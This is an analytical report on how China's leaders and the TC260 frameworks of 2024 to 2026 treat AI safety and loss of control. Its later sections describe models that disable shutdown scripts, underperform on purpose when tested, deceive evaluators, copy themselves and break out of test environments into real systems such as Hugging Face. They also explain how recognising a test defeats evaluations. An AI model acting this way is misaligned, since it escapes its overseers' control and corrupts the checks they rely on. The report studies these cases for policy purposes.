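Ding Xuexiang, who compared AI safety to a car's brakes, gave the Davos speech on 21 January 2025. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, so the topic was within his responsibilities. He called unrestrained international competition in AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a very likely but neglected danger, and said China would not engage in "reckless" competition.

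AI Safety in China describes Ding's "gray rhino" remark as a heightened expression of concern. Chinese leaders rarely use the term for a specific risk, and when they used it about finance, the government tended to take concrete action as well. However, Ding applied it to competition between countries, not to AI systems. China was then under American export controls on advanced chips and had its own reasons to condemn the race. The remark is therefore better evidence of Beijing's views on rivalry than of its views on loss of control.

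Two domestic texts followed within six weeks and attracted less attention abroad. On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which replaced the 2005 version. It lists AI safety among the risks that authorities must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later the Politburo held its 19th study session, on building a "safer China", where Li Yan, a law professor, lectured. Xi classed AI risks under public security, alongside natural disasters, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and called for prevention.

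This was almost the same list as in item 51 of the plenum decision. Seven months after the Central Committee placed AI among public hazards, the Politburo and the emergency planners were treating it as an established category of hazard. Neither text was aimed at foreigners, which is evidence that the safety language is not purely diplomatic.

Economic policy makers showed less interest. *AI Safety in China* reported that the premier's March 2025 Government Work Report, the main annual statement of the government's priorities, added references to large models and AI in robots but did not mention AI safety.

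### The April 2025 study session

People's Daily's list of the current Politburo's study sessions includes only one on AI itself, the 20th, held on 25 April 2025. The session's title gave equal weight to the "development and supervision" (发展和监管) of AI, but the headline of the readout instead stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

Zheng Nanning, the lecturer, was president of Xi'an Jiaotong University from 2003 to 2014 and a delegate to three party congresses. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes Zheng as a specialist in computer vision, pattern recognition and computing hardware who had rarely spoken in public about large models. In DigiChina's collection of comments on the session, Helen Toner of Georgetown University took the choice of speaker as a sign that the newest systems did not especially interest the Politburo. Zheng's public warning that summer about self-improving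 AI makes that inference less certain, since an expert may tell the leadership things that are not in their publications.

The length of each passage gives a rough measure of the readout's emphasis. In the Chinese text published by Interpret: China, a translation library run by the American think tank CSIS, one paragraph deals with risk and takes up about 110 of roughly 1,000 characters, or 11%. Three paragraphs on core technology, industrial use, and funding and talent make up almost 40%. A paragraph on international cooperation is slightly longer than the one on risk.

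Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, also writing for DigiChina, point out that even one full paragraph on safety was unusual, because high-level documents often give it a sentence or two. One of the paragraph's two new elements was Xi's description of AI's risks and challenges as "unprecedented", a word Chinese leaders had not used for AI risks before. He also called AI's opportunities unprecedented, but English translations lose a slight difference in the Chinese. The opportunities are 前所未有 (never existed before), while the risks are 前所未遇 (never encountered before).

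Xi also called for a system of "technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Concordia AI ranks this among the most specific descriptions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to that time. It is more specific than the plenum's "supervision system" because it names three tasks that an agency could be assigned. But these are the usual steps of emergency management and would apply equally to a flood or an epidemic. Xi did not say what the monitors should look for in an AI system or who should respond if they found it.

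Experts disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulatory action soon. Toner was struck by how closely the readout followed earlier party messages despite the changes in technology. The readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or superintelligence, and it dropped the term "general AI" from the April 2023 meeting. Wagner and Zhou thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the members had discussed frontier risks.

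Toner's observation is more useful for judging loss of control specifically, because a leader can call risks unprecedented while thinking mainly of unemployment, fake videos or foreign sanctions. Singer's reading better describes the general trend, because the new mechanisms were instructions to Chinese officials and later texts repeated them.

The readout also uses "controllable" in two senses, so a reader can infer little from the word alone. In the paragraph on core technology, Xi called for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控, "independent and controllable", here meaning free of problematic foreign dependencies. Three paragraphs later, he called for AI itself to be safe, reliable and 可控. Paul Triolo interpreted the call for domestic chips and software as a response to the risk of falling behind in AI, which the leadership probably sees as an existential threat.

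Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the same three adjectives in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. The surrounding passage dealt with AI's explosive development, advanced countries that block latecomers, and risks to civilisation and the global balance of power. Concordia AI thinks repeating the slogan suggests concern about loss of control. This inference seems too strong, because officials had used the slogan since 2018 for almost every kind of AI risk.

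### The Five-Year Plan and a missing phrase

In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to Xi's explanation of the text (reprinted by the party committee of Fujian's drug regulator), he led the drafting group, with four other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as deputies. The Recommendations therefore have roughly the same political weight as the Third Plenum decision.

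Their main passage on AI begins with the goals of wider adoption across the economy and taking the lead in industrial applications. The party then promises to "strengthen AI governance" (加强人工智能治理) and to improve the relevant laws, policies, rules for use and ethical guidelines. This list repeats the one from the April study session almost word for word, but the passage leaves out the session's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response. A separate sentence on national security includes AI, data, biology, nuclear technology, space and the deep sea among the emerging fields in which China must build up its security capabilities.

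The plan confirmed AI as both an economic priority and a security matter but added no detail about either kind of risk. The omission counts slightly against the view that the leadership treats these risks as a priority, because ministries use the Recommendations to set their own tasks, and a mention of loss of control or testing would have given them a basis for related work.

The Politburo's next relevant session, on 30 January 2026, covered "future industries", which include quantum technology, brain–computer interfaces and robots with AI. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the research academy that also tests AI models, gave the lecture. In the readout, also on Interpret: China, Xi asked officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险), without being more specific.

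But in the full speech, published in *Qiushi*'s 11th issue of the year, Xi called for advance preparation against new types of risk, including "technology getting out of control" (技术失控), ethical violations and the abuse of data, according to Northwest A&F University's copy of the Chinese text. He also repeated the formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response, this time for future industries in general. The English translation, Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), comes from the same issue.

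This may be the most valuable sentence Xi has published on the subject for deciding between the three readings. He addressed it to the Politburo at a meeting about industrial policy, with no foreign audience to impress, which is hard to explain under the declaration reading. But the warning covered every future industry, and the editors of the readout evidently thought officials did not need it. Party journals also edit speeches before publication, so the printed text does not prove that Xi used these exact words in January.

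The official list in People's Daily skips the 13th session and ends with the 25th, in April 2026. It includes one more session on a topic close to AI, the 23rd, in November 2025, where another law professor lectured on governing the online environment. On the state side, Premier Li Qiang led a State Council study session on AI in February 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) opens with Li's call for innovation, industrial growth and wider use.

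### July 2026

Xi spoke about AI risk twice within ten days in July 2026. He first did so on 8 July, at a gathering in Beijing of prize-winning researchers, members of the two national academies and delegates of the national science association (Xinhua, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation*, 2026). In the text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he listed AI first among fields where China had recently produced major original work.

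The same speech called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi's 2018 reference to potential risks supports this reading. Xiaomeng Lu noticed that the speech also discussed safety more substantively than earlier ones, which tended to mention it at the end or briefly among other governance topics.

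On 17 July Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, using part of it to promote China's diplomatic proposals and a new international AI organisation. *【Bilingual】习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026) gives the speech in Chinese and the official English. In the main safety passage, Xi begins by calling AI a "trusted tool for humanity" (人类的可信工具). He then asks governments to take "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously, repeats the April 2025 formula on monitoring, warning and response, and ends by promising that AI will remain "always under human control".

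Little of this was new except its prominence and the adjectives "inherent" and "secondary", which also name two of the three risk classes in TC260's Framework 2.0, published ten months earlier. Speechwriters seem to have taken the terms from the standards committee or from a source that both used, which suggests that technical vocabulary can reach the top leader from lower levels. In DigiChina's discussion of the speech, Rebecca Arcesati reads the phrase as a possible sign that Xi worries about design flaws in models as well as their misuse.

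The term "loss of control" comes near the end, where the English and Chinese versions differ. In English, Xi says that with AI advancing so fast, "we must" make oversight precise and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese uses a proportional construction (越……越……) to say that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures for preventing loss of control (防范失控的措施) must improve. Read literally, the Chinese principle is stronger because it ties the level of precaution to the speed of development. If officials took it seriously, a sudden jump in the ability of Chinese models would itself be a reason to tighten controls.

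Elsewhere the English version is more cautious, saying that China places "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign reader could easily conclude from this that safety comes first. In Chinese, Xi says that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (坚持发展和安全并重), a standard party formula that a Chinese official would recognise as an instruction to pursue both. The sentence then compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

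The Politburo discussed AI again on 30 July, at its meeting on the economy. According to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet that quoted Xinhua, it called for deeper implementation of the "AI Plus" campaign, which promotes AI across the economy, new forms of the "intelligent economy" and, finally, improvements to "the AI governance system" (完善人工智能治理体系). The sentence mentions no risks. That afternoon the members held their 27th study session, on the armed forces. Xi called for the military to use more unmanned and intelligent technology and to gradually build an "intelligent" military system. The readout on Dangjian, a party-building website under the party's propaganda department, includes no warning about controlling such systems.

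Neither of the summaries the Politburo published thirteen days after the Shanghai speech repeated the speech's language on human control. The January session is a reason not to read too much into this, because a fuller text might contain more. But most officials receive the summaries first, and the July version emphasised the use of AI.

### Old formulas and new words

The table separates the wording by its first appearance in a text from the party leadership.

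| Wording | First appearance | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | Study session, October 2018 | Study session, April 2025; Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
| "Always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai speech |
| A system for supervising AI safety (人工智能安全监管制度) | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | April 2025, reworded as improving AI supervision, without *anquan* |
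| Monitoring, warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) | Study session, April 2025 | Session on future industries, January 2026; Shanghai speech |
| "Loss of control" (失控) | January 2026, of technology in general | Shanghai speech, of AI |

The leaders have tended to add new phrases without defining the earlier ones more closely. "Controllable" had no stated meaning in 2018 and still had none in July 2026. The exception is the sequence of monitoring, warning and response, which officials could turn into tasks. Xi used it in three different settings within fifteen months, which suggests a settled policy line.

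The readouts quoted here, the passages on AI in the Third Plenum decision and the Recommendations, and the Shanghai speech do not mention misalignment or AI systems that seek power, deceive their testers or copy themselves. The closest reference is a sentence in the Shanghai speech about shaping "the values of AI" with "humanity's common values" (用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观). Alignment researchers also talk about giving AI human values, but Xi's sentence is in a passage on cultural diversity, and "humanity's common values" is an established term in Chinese diplomacy. The sentence concerns whose values AI should express, not whether a model will pursue the goals its developers gave it.

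The leaders could have used existing language to be more explicit about that second problem. When Xi spoke in Shanghai, TC260's first Framework had been public for 22 months. It warned that AI might acquire resources, reproduce itself and, in China Media Project's translation, "seek external power".

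## Loss of control in the 2024 and 2025 Frameworks

The first Framework lists AI that seeks power as the last of its 26 risks and gives no countermeasure specific to it. A year later, in version 2.0, TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control, an appendix that reserves final decisions for humans, and mechanisms for stopping a system in an emergency. Engineers could build some of these with ordinary tools, but other measures restate the aim of staying in control without describing how.

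### From a named risk to a countermeasure

In both versions, TC260 names a risk and assigns it to a class. It then lists technical countermeasures, which people who build or run AI systems can apply directly, and governance measures such as registration, research and public education. Safety guidelines come at the end. In version 1.0, a closing table links most of these parts, so a reader can look up a risk and find the corresponding measures.

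TC260 classes "unreliable output", such as a chatbot inventing facts, as an inherent risk because it comes from the model itself. The technical measures listed in the table are making the system's reasoning easier to explain and following secure development standards. The governance measures are more research on explainability and a responsible system for developing and using AI.

Some of the table's pairings of risks and measures look careless. The only technical measure listed for failures in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and energy systems is tracing the end use of AI to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction with it. An odd pairing is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters believed about a risk, and may only mean that nobody had tested the table on real cases.

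### The last of 26 risks

The official English text of version 1.0 describes the danger that AI will acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek "external power" and attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 lists this under "ethical risks", a category of application risks, which come from the use of AI. The other two ethical risks are worsening discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. The phrase "loss of control" appears instead in the entry on cars and energy systems, where it means a malfunction caused by improper use or an outside attack.

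An AI that copies itself against its developer's wishes would fit better among the inherent risks, which come with more useful measures. For risks from models and algorithms, TC260 recommends research on explainability, partly to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", which is close to a description of misalignment. For risks from AI systems, it recommends sharing information about threats, making emergency plans and holding drills. TC260 doesn't connect either set of measures to the power-seeking scenario in its table.

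The scenario's only technical countermeasure is a call for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". TC260 does not describe these measures, and limits them to AI in government departments, critical information infrastructure and other areas that directly affect public safety or health. They would not cover a model that began copying itself inside a company's laboratory, because they apply based on where people use a system, not what it can do.

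TC260 proposes the same five governance measures for this scenario as for the other twelve application risks, which include phishing emails and unlabelled deepfakes. One of the five could matter a great deal for frontier risk. Under it, developers would register any AI system whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", and such systems would have safety protection from design to maintenance. This rule would cover a powerful model even if nobody had put it to a sensitive use. But TC260 gives no figure for the threshold and no method of measuring reasoning capacity, so developers can't tell which models the rule would cover.

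Version 1.0 ends with 35 guidelines for four groups: developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. The clearest instruction on human control is for users in key sectors, who should make sure AI operates with human authorisation and stays under human control. They should also be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. None of the ten guidelines for developers calls for a way to stop a running model. Service providers should reserve the right to end a service early if a customer misuses it.

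AI Safety in China concluded that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks. The text supports this judgement on loss of control, since it describes a vivid scenario but includes no matching measure. This gap is what we would expect if the declaration reading is right, but it could also come from haste or inexperience. TC260 was writing its first general list of AI risks, and in 2024 safety researchers elsewhere had few tested methods to offer it.

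### A sudden "leap" in intelligence

CNCERT, the computer emergency centre, organised the drafting of version 2.0 with research institutes and companies, according to the CAC announcement translated by Geopolitechs, which calls the result a "technical document". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the drafters explain in the preface that they updated the framework because of advances "beyond expectation". They mention reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small open models that make AI much easier to deploy.

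The table compares what the two versions contain on loss of control.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same steps, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| Class | Application risk, under ethics | Secondary risk |
| General principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
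| Final human decision | No general principle; guidelines on human control for users in key sectors | First item in an appendix on trustworthy AI |
| Means of stopping a system | Unspecified emergency measures | Circuit breakers and one-click control |

The "leap" is the main change to the scenario. In the English version Jiang quotes, TC260 warns of "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" that could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control". If AI improves gradually, developers can test each model and tighten their controls as dangerous skills appear. But a model that improves suddenly could pass several warning signs between two tests, so developers would need safeguards in place beforehand. The new wording therefore supports early precautions better than the old wording did.

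Another apparent change probably comes from the translation. The English text of version 2.0 introduces the scenario with "it cannot be excluded", while that of version 1.0 has "there is a risk". But the Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the 2024 passage with the same hedge as version 2.0, so the Chinese was probably just as cautious in 2024.

Engineers can test for parts of the scenario. The Shanghai AI Laboratory began publishing work of this kind a few months before version 2.0 appeared. By that autumn it had put 21 language models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a threatened cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China. Scientists have no accepted test for self-awareness, however. A system could also escape its operators without being self-aware, so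 including self-awareness makes the scenario less useful as a guide to what developers should look for.

TC260 also moved the scenario to a new class, secondary risks, although Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as if it already had this class. It also covers falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and users' emotional dependence on chatbots. Losing control of AI would affect society as widely as any of these, but its causes may lie in how a developer trained one model. Classing it with broad social effects gives that developer little reason to think the problem is theirs.

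The new principle (可信应用、防范失控) is the Framework's fifth, and TC260 kept it in version 3.0. The appendix, on fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, states it in somewhat more practical terms. According to Sheehan and Singer, its first item calls for a system of human control at "critical stages", so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority". Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" human control and value alignment, but the Framework is voluntary.

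### The commentaries by Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun

Two Chinese experts presented the addition as a major change, even though the document is voluntary. One of them, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Hong also thought one of the most important updates was that policy now considered existential risks, such as people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or AI developing uncontrollable behaviour.

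Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang said the core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang added that version 2.0 went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation", and that the Framework should protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

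The CAC published Wang's commentary on its website. The Straits Times also describes a commentary on the site, without naming its author, that mentions "AI breaking loose" and otherwise closely resembles Hong's. A regulator concerned only with content would have had little reason to give Chinese readers an explanation about human survival. The commentaries are therefore some evidence that the CAC accepts human survival as a proper subject for policy, though they don't show how high a priority it is. Commentators on an official site also have good reason to make a new document sound important, and Wang's employer works on frontier safety. Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as useful but imperfect guides to what regulators will do.

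Other experts have summarised version 2.0 without mentioning human survival. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026) reproduces a state television interview with Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Asked how the three versions differed, Wen said that version 2.0 paid more attention to secondary risks, including those to jobs and ethics, and proposed principles for trustworthy AI. Hong's commentary also praised the Framework's measures on labelling and tracing AI-generated content as close to American and European practice.

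### Weapons knowledge and open models

Version 2.0 also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This is a different problem from an AI that escapes its operators, because a chatbot that gives a terrorist useful instructions is doing what its user wants.

TC260 had warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or obtain such weapons. The new passage explains how this could happen. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind the weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search outside documents while composing an answer.

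Sheehan and Singer quote the countermeasure of excluding sensitive data on these weapons from training, which Version 1.0 already contained in almost the same words. It addresses the first of the two routes but not the second, because a model can still search for a document it never saw in training. Developers would also have to decide what counts as sensitive. They could remove a manual on making nerve agents with little effect on the model's usefulness, but removing the underlying chemistry would make it worse at designing medicines and pesticides.

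Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download. One risk is that a flaw in an open model spreads to every product that other companies build on it; TC260 had described a similar problem in 2024 for foundation models in general. The other is that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models" of their own.

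Sheehan and Singer find the response "unsatisfying" because TC260 calls only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Better assessment could help an honest company fix its product, but it would not stop a criminal from deliberately removing the safeguards. Chinese companies release many of the world's most widely used open models, and in 2024 TC260 itself recommended open-source release to strengthen the supply chain. The drafters may have found it easier to name the danger than to propose limits on a practice that serves national policy.

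### Grading an invented system

Version 1.0 did not grade risks by severity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which divides systems into four levels and sets requirements for each. In version 2.0, TC260 introduced five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors choose among them based on a system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application.

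Suppose a provincial electricity company uses an AI agent to plan repairs and switch circuits at 40 substations, which supply 3 million homes. The agent works for hours without supervision. An assessor who scores each factor from 1 to 5 might give the agent a 4 for intelligence, because it plans and acts alone but only in one field. The assessor might give a 5 for the nature of the application, because a mistake could cut off power to hospitals, and a 3 for scale, because the agent serves a single province.

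Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a formula for combining the three factors into one level, and the choice of formula makes a large difference to the result. The table uses invented scores to compare two simple rules, averaging the scores and taking the highest. It also includes a small trial of the agent and a more capable successor that the developer has not yet released.

| System | Intelligence | Application | Scale | Level by average | Level by highest score |
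|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 40 substations | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0, major | 5, extremely serious |
| Trial at one substation | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.3, considerable | 5, extremely serious |
| Successor in the laboratory | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.3, moderate | 5, extremely serious |

The last row is the most important for loss of control. Two of TC260's three factors describe how people use a system, and a model in training has no users or application yet, so averaging the scores gives the most capable of the three systems the lowest grade. But a sudden "leap" in intelligence would probably first occur in a developer's laboratory. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but it gives all three systems the same grade, so a regulator can't use the grades to decide which to inspect first.

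The assessor would also need a way to measure intelligence. One assessor might count the steps an agent can complete alone, another might use exam results, and a third might test whether the model can copy itself or hide its behaviour from testers. Only the third test would directly measure abilities that could lead to loss of control.

None of the three factors covers the quality of the safeguards. An agent with a well-tested emergency switch would get the same grade as one with no switch, so a company could not lower its grade by improving its safeguards. The factors also leave out the probability of an accident. Low probability was the main reason the think-tank report covered by AI Safety in China ranked loss of control medium-to-low, so an assessor who used only TC260's factors could reach a very different result.

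TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, which Sheehan and Singer call "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Adapting it by sector makes sense for the electricity company, because an energy regulator knows what happens when a substation fails. But a general model that writes software, gives medical advice and runs other agents belongs to no single sector. The separate standard that TC260 began preparing may settle some of these questions, though its title refers to grading AI applications, which suggests it may not cover unreleased models.

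The grades also have no legal consequences by themselves, unlike the European levels. But Wen expects regulators to measure companies against the Framework during inspections, which would give a high grade some practical effect.

### What an engineer could carry out

Geopolitechs slightly underrates version 1.0 by calling it a "declaration" and overrates version 2.0 by calling it an "instruction manual". It counts more than 30 measures in the later guidelines, but the 2024 version already had 35, including one of the supposedly new examples, a way to restore an earlier version of a model. The later guidelines are more specific about when to act, because TC260 reorganised them by stage, from development to daily use.

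The next table sorts the main measures on loss of control, weapons knowledge and open models by whether an engineer could act on them.

| Countermeasure | Version | Could an engineer carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version of a product | 1.0 and 2.0 | Yes, on servers the company controls |
| Return to human or traditional methods after an accident | 1.0 | Yes, if staff keep practising them |
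| Keep logs of a running system | 2.0 | Yes |
| Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | Yes, once someone decides what should trigger them |
| Final human decision at critical stages | 2.0 | Partly; someone must choose the stages |
| Exclude weapons data from training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Partly; retrieval remains open |
| "Effective and reliable" alignment algorithms | 1.0 | No; this is an unsolved research problem |
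| Emergency management and control measures | 1.0 | No; the phrase restates the goal |
| Stronger assessment of flaws in open models | 2.0 | Not without a test or a required result |

Circuit breakers and one-click control are the most concrete additions. A circuit breaker would sit between an agent and its tools, check each action, and automatically withdraw access if the agent crossed a limit. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single command. Engineers have to keep both controls where the agent can't alter them, because some models have disabled their shutdown scripts.

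TC260 suggests these mechanisms for "extreme situations", but deciding when a situation is extreme is hard. The electricity company might choose as triggers an attempt by the agent to copy its own files, or any command to disconnect more than three substations at once. If it chooses no triggers, it could install the button without anyone having clear authority to press it. Staff will also hesitate if a false alarm could leave a city without power, so a company that wants the mechanism to work would have to agree on the triggers in advance and rehearse responding to them.

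Final human decision has a similar gap, because the phrase "critical stages" leaves developers and users to choose which decisions need a person's approval. If a bank's agent approved 10,000 payments a day and an employee spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take about 83 hours of work every day. The bank could hire a dozen people to do this, but they would probably approve almost everything by habit. It would do better to require approval only for large or unusual payments, but the safeguard's value would then depend entirely on how well the bank picked them.

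The workable measures also assume that the developer still runs the system. After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot stop those copies or replace them with an earlier version. TC260 discussed open models and emergency controls in the same document, but a control that works on a hosted chatbot offers little protection against a modified copy abroad.

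A week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 issued a guideline on responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guideline has four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Under it, service providers should monitor their systems, suspend a service or retrain a model where necessary, and report significant incidents to regulators. It does not mention loss of control. If the electricity company's agent ignored a command to stop and no hacker was involved, the operators would have a procedure for suspending the service but no category under which to report the incident.

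## What the 2026 Framework added

Framework 3.0 lists disobedience and deception among the ordinary defects of AI models, in the same group as inventing facts. A year earlier, TC260, the committee behind the framework, had treated AI escaping its operators' control as a possibility nobody could rule out. The new version keeps that warning but also describes models that have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken into outside computers.

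TC260 released the document on 14 September 2026, as American researchers were warning that AI could escape human control. The release again coincided with the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Although that is a domestic event, the Chinese text is followed by an English translation of about 80 pages. The translation renders the same Chinese word for one class of risks (衍生) as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so the Chinese is the safer guide to what the drafters meant.

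### Self-improvement in the preface

TC260 opens the preface by describing a year of technical progress in which models have become better at planning long tasks and at complex reasoning, and AI has been moving from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". This progress creates two new dangers: AI makes cyberattacks larger and more automatic, and failures in computer networks can spread to the physical world.

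The preface also says that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms optimise themselves and improve recursively. It raises the question of whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but says only that the question needs "attention and vigilance".

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. A model might write the code for training its successor and choose which experiments to run, and the successor would do the same work faster. People could lose control of this process because its speed would leave them less time to test each model before the next one arrived. They could also lose control if a flaw in one model's goals passed into the models it helped train and reviewers no longer understood the work well enough to notice.

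Version 2.0 had warned of sudden "leaps" in intelligence, and self-improvement is one way such a leap could happen, including in China. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improvement has come, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

The preface is therefore bolder in describing the danger than in proposing a response, since a laboratory could show "attention and vigilance" without changing anything. It would have been more useful to ask laboratories to tell regulators before letting a model run most of the research on its successor. Yearly revisions may also be too slow for a technology that accelerates. If the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between one Framework and the next.

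### Disobedience as a defect of the model

The new entry covers behaviour that "departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 writes that, to complete a task or reach a goal, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

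The new entry is much closer to a description of misalignment than anything in the leadership's speeches. It describes a model that pursues its task at the expense of the rules, which can happen without an attacker or self-awareness. Because self-awareness isn't required, an engineer can check for everything in the entry. One simple test is to give an agent an account with limited permissions, set it a task that would be easier with more permissions, and log what it does.

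In another entry in the same group, TC260 suggests a cause. It writes that a model will fail to "internalise" safety rules if developers do too little alignment during training. It also criticises both closed and open releases. Developers of closed models design the safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. With open models, other people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy.

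Together, the two entries place much of the responsibility for a disobedient model on whoever trained it. Version 2.0 did not do this when it classed AI escape as a secondary risk.

### The incidents behind the first box

A text box after the entry describes three kinds of incident. TC260 attributes them to "industry reports" and does not name any company, model or researcher, but their probable origins are fairly clear.

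- **Resisting shutdown.** The case of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script closely matches experiments that Palisade Research, an American safety organisation, published in 2025. In these, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the script that was about to switch it off and went on solving mathematics problems.
- **Underperforming when tested.** Some models recognised that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. This resembles a December 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a British evaluator, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill.
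- **Breaking out of a test.** Models trying to raise their scores used flaws in the test environment to escape isolation and enter real systems outside. This is almost certainly the incident of July 2026, when, as Thorbecke recounts, an OpenAI agent left its evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Later accounts of the July incident add details that the box omits. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be acting mainly to learn the evaluation's scoring method. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI devoted its first topical brief to the case. According to the panel, the agent also deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. The brief came out a week after Framework 3.0, so TC260 must have worked from earlier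 reports.

The box lists these incidents together, although they are different kinds of evidence. Palisade and Apollo designed artificial situations to find out whether a model would misbehave at all. Their results show that models can misbehave but are a poor guide to how often they do so in normal use. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents entered a real company's systems.

Six weeks later, Hu Naying, a safety official at CAICT (the industry ministry's research academy), drew finer distinctions in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026). Hu wrote that breaking into a working system is more dangerous than looking up published test material, and that some evaluators had switched off the safeguards that protect public products. Hu didn't think the incidents proved that AI is generally out of control or conscious. But Hu reported that CAICT had reproduced the behaviour, with some frontier models exceeding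 their authority and attacking real systems under certain test conditions. This makes the Framework's entry more credible, because the box itself relies on other people's reports.

The box ends with three things that such behaviour puts at risk: people's ability to control a system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the effectiveness of safety evaluations. Interruptibility gives the leadership's word "controllable" at least one meaning that engineers can test, by checking whether a system stops on command.

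The doubt about evaluations is more awkward for TC260, because the Framework relies on them. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that can solve more than 20 of 100 hacking problems. A model that could solve 60 but recognises the test and solves only 15 would avoid the restriction. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace, one of the bodies that drafted the Framework, told state television that the official approach was for testers to keep changing the content and scenarios of their tests, and for companies' own assessments to be followed by third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Changing the tests would make them harder for a model to recognise. The extra checks would help less, because companies, third parties and regulators would all get the same wrong result if they used the same recognisable test.

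### Attacks that nobody ordered

TC260 puts cyberattacks that agents start on their own in a different class, application risks. It says that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break rules, form an intention to attack without being prompted, and carry out the attack autonomously. In severe cases, it says, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

Suppose the electricity company's agent from the earlier example, which plans repairs at 40 substations, needs a contractor's password-protected repair schedule to finish its plan. It finds a weakness in the contractor's website and takes the file. Nobody asked it to break in, and the company's defences against criminals would not have stopped it, because the attack came from the company's own trusted system. The contractor would also have trouble deciding whom to blame.

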